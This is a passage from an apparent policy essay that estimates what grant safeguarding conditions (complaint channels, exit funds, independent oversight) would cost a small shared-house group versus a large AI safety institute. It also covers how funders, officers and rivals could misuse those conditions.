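Suppose one grantee is a three-person organization that spends $300,000 a year. The founder and both employees live in a house that the founder rents and sublets. Another grantee is an institute that spends $20 million a year and has 100 staff, ten of whom live in its housing. The costs below are guesses, except the $5,500 per person for leaving, which comes from the earlier example of a fellow with $3,000 in savings.

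| Condition | Shared house | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Signed terms | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| Outside person for complaints | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Money for leaving, returned if unused | $11,000 | $55,000 |
| Someone who can dismiss the founder | $21,000 | $0, because it has a board |
| Total | $35,500 | $85,000 |
| Share of yearly spending | 12% | 0.4% |

The rules on debugging, drugs and speech cost almost nothing in either case. Independent control is the expensive item for the small group. The group is unlikely to find a good board of its own, so the table includes an assumed fee of 7% of its grant for a fiscal sponsor, a larger charity that employs the staff and holds the money. The sponsor would also handle contracts and payroll, which could save some of the other costs. The two employees would need their own leases from the landlord, who might refuse. If so, the funder could pay for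 rooms elsewhere or accept another arrangement for six months.

An investigation would strain the small group's budget most. If an outside lawyer charged $25,000, that would be about 8% of the group's yearly spending and 0.1% of the institute's. The group's founder would have a strong financial reason to call a complaint a misunderstanding, so the funder should pay for the first investigation from a separate budget.

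The institute can meet every condition on paper and still fail to protect its staff. CEA had HR staff and a board, and the document about Fran still circulated for nine months. When a grantee is large, the funder learns more by calling a few people who left last year than by reading another policy.

None of this affects a group that takes no grants and lives on a founder's savings. Strict conditions could push a few groups to do the same, which is another reason for funders to cover the cost of complying and give small groups time to do it.

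### When the funder becomes the pressure

A funder that supplies more than half of a field's money can enforce these conditions better than anyone else, but it can also do more damage with them. An employee who reports her director may fear that the funder will close the whole project and put her colleagues out of work. The director can use that fear without making a threat, by remarking that everyone's salary depends on a good relationship with the funder. The two months' pay in the draft would reduce that fear, but people who expect to lose their jobs may still stay silent.

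Programme officers and rival organisations can also misuse safeguarding conditions. An officer who dislikes a grantee's research might use its housing arrangements as a pretext for scrutiny, and a rival could pass on a rumour just before a renewal decision. It is safer for a separate officer to handle safeguarding reports and tell the programme officer only what the grantee must change. Grantees also need somewhere outside the funder to complain about its staff, who may be their friends, housemates or former partners.

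Grant conditions can spread a weak theory as easily as a good rule. The National Law Review essay objects that American anti-trafficking grants required recipients to train police and judges in an approach that discounts a victim's consent. Whether or not the criticism is fair, an AI safety funder could do something similar by requiring every grantee to use its preferred cult checklist. Hundreds of people would then learn to avoid whatever the checklist treats as a warning sign, such as living together or talking about extinction at dinner, and some would lose friendships that protected them.

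Funders could reduce the burden of checks on pay, housing and complaints by accepting each other's results. They should not share a secret list of people to avoid or agree to reject the same grantees automatically. If one funder misreads a complaint and rejects a group, the group needs another funder that will examine the evidence independently.
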